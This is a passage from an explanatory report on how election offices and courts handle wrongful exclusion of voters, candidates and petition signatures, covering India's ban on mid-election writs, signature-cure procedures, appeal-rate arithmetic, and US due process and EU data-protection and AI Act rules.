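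Three days after the rejection, the Supreme Court of India dismissed the challenge in *Meenakshi Natarajan versus Election Commission of India* (2026) without deciding who was right. India's constitution allows a challenge to an election only through an election petition, and the Court has held since 1952 that "election" covers the whole process. The lawyer argued that judges should at least step in when a rejection is obviously illegal. The Court refused because the constitution makes no exception for obvious cases.

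Natarajan could still file a petition after the result, since improper rejection of a nomination is a ground for voiding an election. But this remedy comes after another person has taken the seat, and a new election would not recreate the first.

### Why courts accept short deadlines

The Indian Court quoted its 1952 reasoning that elections should finish on schedule and that disputes should wait until afterwards. If judges could intervene midway, a court's decision before the vote might conflict with the election tribunal's decision after it. Judges who took only the "glaring" cases would still have to examine every case to find them. SCC Online's *Article 329(b) Bars Writ Challenge to Rejection of Nomination Papers* (2026) summarises the Court's concern as certainty and uniformity. Candidates with good lawyers would probably get most of the exceptions.

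There are also practical reasons for a firm deadline. Michigan has to send ballots to certain military voters 45 days before an election, so one late ruling can delay thousands of people's votes. Officials also need time to test new evidence, because a campaign that could submit statements until the last evening could submit forged ones too late for anyone to check.

These are good reasons for a fixed date by which everything must end, but weaker reasons for giving the challenger three days and the office three weeks, as in Drissman's case, or the challenger five days and the office more than five months, as with the amendment. Finality can also favour inclusion. Under the older British rules that the Indian Court quoted, a returning officer's decision to accept a disputed nomination was final, while a decision to reject it could be reversed by petition.

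### What a workable remedy needs

The default status determines who is harmed by delay. American polling places must offer a provisional ballot to a voter whose eligibility is in doubt, and officials set it aside until they settle the question under state law. In West Bengal, people waiting for the appeal tribunals got no such ballot. Courts can also keep a measure or candidate on the ballot during a dispute over a petition, as Arizona's courts did with Proposition 140. This suits disputes that a court can resolve soon after the vote, because someone has to undo the result if the measure or candidate wins and then fails the check.

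A voter should be able to prove the fact in dispute with a different kind of evidence from the kind that failed, such as a photo of a driver's licence. Washington may accept a ballot if the signature on the cure form matches the one on the envelope, which helps a voter whose handwriting has changed since registration. Michigan compared the new signature with the old one on file, so the same voter would fail again.

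The notice should also give the exact reason, because a voter can't answer "invalid signature" without knowing whether the problem is a missing signature, a mismatch or a wrong address. The person should be able to see any record the office relies on, including the words or image behind a language model's judgment. Michigan objected on privacy grounds, because a signature on file could help a forger. To address this, a judge could view the signatures in private, or the office could show each voter only their own.

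Someone other than the official who made the decision should review it. The state review of Drissman's petition, for example, found 23 mistakes by the clerk. The rule for ties also matters. On Michigan's Board, a tied vote on a statement kept the signature out, so two members could block it.

Help reaches voters unevenly when it comes mainly from campaigns. In Nevada's 2024 general election, voters cured a record number of ballots, but officials still discarded more than 9,000 over signature problems, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada breaks signature curing record; 9K ballots tossed because of invalid signatures*. About 40% of the cured ballots came from Democrats and a quarter from Republicans, while most of the discarded ballots came from people registered with no party. Campaigns have little reason to call anyone but their own supporters. Free help from the election office,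 or from a neutral group such as the one that assisted voters in Michigan, would reach more of the people campaigns don't contact.

Finally, the schedule has to leave time for a ruling. Justice Noah Hood pointed out that Michigan's deadline for judging petitions almost coincides with its deadline for settling the ballot, which can make timely relief "functionally impossible". Hood suggested that staff publish their findings within two months of the filing, or at least a month before the ballot is final.

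### How many of the 2,997 get back

Suppose 30% of the 2,997 wrongly excluded people appeal in time and 80% of them win. Then 899 people appeal, 719 are restored, and 2,278 remain excluded. The table shows how these numbers change if more people appeal or more of them win.

| Share who appeal in time | Share of appeals won | Restored | Still excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, as in Michigan's fraud cases | 80% | 168 | 2,829 |
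| 30% | 80% | 719 | 2,278 |
| 30% | 100% | 899 | 2,098 |
| 60% | 80% | 1,439 | 1,558 |

Doubling the number of people who reach an ordinary appeal body helps more than making that body perfect. Appeals also help only if somebody decides them in time, which almost never happened in West Bengal.

After the software, the reviewers and the appeals, the office in the example has excluded 990 ineligible people and 2,278 eligible ones. Even if wrongly excluding someone is no worse than wrongly admitting someone, the office would have done better to admit everyone. That would still be true with a cure rate of 60%, like Washington's, which would leave about 1,199 eligible people excluded. Washoe County's 70% would leave 899, making screening slightly better than admitting everyone, but only for someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad.

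### American law

The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 bars systematic removals in the 90 days before a federal primary or general election. For the election of 3 November 2026, the last day for such removals was 5 August. States may still remove people who ask to leave the roll, who have died or whom state law disqualifies for a criminal conviction, and they may act on information about one individual.

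Florida argued that the 90-day limit did not cover noncitizens, whose registrations were never valid. In *Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State* (2014), a federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that eligible voters removed shortly before an election will probably be unable to correct the mistake in time. But in October 2024, after a lower court ordered Virginia to restore about 1,600 people it had removed within the 90 days, the Supreme Court suspended the order without explanation six days before the election. Virginia had same-day registration, so an eligible person could still cast a provisional ballot.

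For new applicants, mail ballots and petitions, the main federal protection is due process, the constitutional rule that the government must use fair procedures before taking away a protected interest. Courts apply a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about disability benefits. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing the safeguard.

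In *Mathews* the government won, partly because a person who later proved the decision wrong would receive the missed payments. A missed vote cannot be restored later, so the same test should favour voters more. Courts usually lack an estimate of how many votes early notice would save, and the Pennsylvania study provides one. If a county finds 400 defective ballots, sending 400 early notices would save roughly 100 votes.

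Pennsylvania's Supreme Court used the test after the 2024 election, holding that a county had violated voters' rights by hiding defects it already knew about. The ruling did not cover counties that wait until Election Day to look for defects, which is the more common reason voters are not notified, so a county can avoid the duty to notify by checking later.

### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. National law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that the regulation covers the organisation of elections. In a 2023 case about credit scores, it held that producing a score can count as the decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. An election office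 therefore could not avoid the rule by having an official approve every flag from the software without reviewing it.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including human oversight and accuracy, and gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. Its list of high-risk uses covers eligibility for public benefits and applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. It does not name citizenship applications or checks on whether someone may vote, stand for office or sign a petition. The nearest entry covers systems intended to influence election results or how people vote, which is not the purpose of a tool for cleaning the voter roll, even if its errors could change a result.

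The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only applies rules written by people, which would put many of the systems in these cases outside the Act. SAVE's field comparisons and the family rules in West Bengal would probably not count as AI. A language model that read nomination forms would count, but the high-risk duties would probably still not apply to it.

The Act's duties on listed systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, though many systems that public authorities already used had until August 2030. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 at the latest. An asylum or visa applicant refused in late 2026 may therefore not yet have the right to an explanation under the Act, but the data protection rule has applied since 2018.
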